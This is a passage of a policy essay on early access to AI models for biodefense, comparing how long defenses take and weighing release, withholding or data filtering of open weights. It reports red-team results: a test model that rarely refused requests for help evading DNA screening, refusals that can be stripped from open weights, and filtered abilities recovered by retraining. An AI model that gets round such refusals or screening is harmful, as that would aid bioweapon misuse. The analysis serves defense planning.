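Another problem for early access is that the 100 days start when scientists identify a threat. Before the weights are published, nobody knows which pathogen an attacker might make, or whether anyone will make one. A software team can search a program for flaws and fix the ones it finds, but a vaccine developer can't run trials against every possible virus. It can prepare general methods and prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, which is useful but will take years.

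| Defense | How long it takes | What three to six months could complete |
|---|---|---|
| Screening update for one toxin | One or two weeks in 2023 | The whole update |
| Screening update tested on many proteins | Nine or ten months in 2023–24 | Perhaps the whole update, with the test prepared in advance |
| Medical test for a new disease | Days to design, longer to supply to laboratories | Checks of existing tests, and plans for new ones |
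| New vaccine | Target of 100 days; 326 days for Covid-19 | Early research, but no vaccine against an unknown threat |
| Stockpiles of drugs and protective equipment | Usually years | Orders for products that already exist |
| Better ventilation in buildings | Years across a country | Plans, and portable air filters in some rooms |

Unlike a vaccine, the last two defenses work without anyone knowing the pathogen, because a good mask or air filter stops many kinds of airborne particles. But a government has to fund them, factories have to make the equipment, and someone has to replace supplies as they expire. Better ventilation also requires building work in thousands of schools, hospitals and offices, and AI can't do much to speed up work that has to wait until a school closes for the summer.

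Commey's formula for the length of a window gives a defense that takes five years on average about a 4% chance of being finished within a 90-day window and before attackers find a substitute, even with the slower attackers.

In a window of several months, defenders could therefore complete a screening update and perhaps some checks of medical tests. For almost everything else, early access could at most help them decide what to start. That may still be valuable. If an agency learned from a model that one type of attack had become much easier, it could order the right equipment a few months sooner. But the developer shouldn't count that order as protection until the equipment arrives.

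### Access programs for biology

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a hosted model for the life sciences that is open only to approved users. On May 29 it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers free use of the model to build tools for pandemic preparedness. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the company also offered federal agencies early access.

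OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites work on outbreak detection, epidemic modeling, medical countermeasures and non-drug measures. Public-health laboratories and vaccine developers would want to do much of the same work during an early-access window. But participants in the program have no publication date to prepare for, so they can take as long as they need.

The other program covers OpenAI's general models. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organizations must describe themselves and their planned work before they can use these models for sensitive biological work. OpenAI takes a similar approach to cybersecurity, but in biology it gives approval to organizations, which makes sense because an employer can also be responsible for its staff's training and laboratory safety.

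Anthropic has protected against biological misuse largely by blocking requests. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers meant to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Blocking makes misuse harder, but it doesn't give vaccine laboratories a head start.

Outside testers have had early access too. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, 22 days before its public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early version with its classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings after four days, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

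Three weeks was enough in this case because OpenAI had to change only its own model. But the fix only improved the model's refusals, which users of an open-weight model could remove. For a model with public weights, SecureBio's finding would have been more useful to the screening companies, which could have updated their software to catch what the model designed.

#### Proposals for specialized design tools

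Many AI tools for biology are small, specialized programs that academic laboratories publish openly. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* lists the main ways researchers have proposed to manage them. A laboratory could control access and log each use, train the model to refuse, keep a record of every design, or leave hazardous material out of the training data.

Open weights rule out most of these measures. Leaving material out of the training data is the most promising one for a model that anyone can download, because the model never learns from that material.

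Alexanian suggests an arrangement closer to a defender-first window. She wants IBBIS to build a system that lets AI developers warn the people who need to respond to a new danger before the developers publish. A laboratory with three researchers could use it even if it couldn't afford to host a model for months. The system would help most with screening, where a few companies can fix a problem once they are warned about it.

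### Prepare, withhold or remove the ability

The argument for early access in biology is that delaying a model's release is useful if somebody uses the time to build defenses. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants to keep the most dangerous capabilities from attackers while defenses improve. It sees synthetic DNA as the most promising place to intervene, but counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on securing it. Even a short warning about what a new model can do could help such a small group choose what to work on. Early access could also show that a model adds very little danger, and the developer could then publish it with more confidence.

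The opposing argument is that preparation doesn't help if nobody can finish it in time. Suppose a model makes it much easier to create a dangerous virus, and the only good defenses are vaccines and ventilation. After 90 days of early access, the agencies will understand the danger better, but the public will be almost as exposed as before. In that case, the developer has to choose between keeping the weights private and removing the hazardous ability before publishing them.

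*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) favors strict control of the most advanced models. It compares their weights to sensitive information about weapons of mass destruction and argues that states should keep them from terrorists. But withholding weights works only if attackers have no substitute, and in 2023 Horvitz's team got past DNA screening using only open tools. Stanford biologist Drew Endy warned that too much attention to software flaws could distract from secret state weapons programs. A state with its own scientists may not need a published model.

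Removing a model's ability to help with biological threats would let developers release the rest of it to everyone. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models on text filtered to remove material about biological threats. The models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering would offer less protection against an attacker who already had the right documents.

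Developers can also filter the training data of models trained on DNA. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model it released in 2025. Other researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training the model on viral sequences. Filtering can make misuse harder, but a developer has to test how much harder. Moonshot's attempt to filter hacking ability out of Kimi K3.1 Pro removed only a small part of it. Biology may be easier to separate from a model's ordinary work than hacking is from programming, though a vaccine developer needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker.

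A developer could reduce that drawback by publishing a version trained without the hazardous material and keeping the full model on its own servers for approved laboratories and agencies, with no promise to release it later. Testers would need to try to restore the missing ability in the public version, both by training it further and by giving it relevant documents. If they could do so cheaply, the developer should keep both versions private.

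Different biological dangers may call for different decisions about the same model. If the only serious problem is that the model's designs get past current screening, a window makes sense, and the developer can publish after the screening companies have shipped and tested an update. If the model substantially helps with something that would take years of preparation to defend against, another 90 days won't solve the problem. Before the window opens, the developer should ask the recipients working on biology which defenses they can finish in that time and which they can only begin. For dangers whose defenses can't be finished in time, the developer should withhold the weights or remove the relevant ability, unless attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere.
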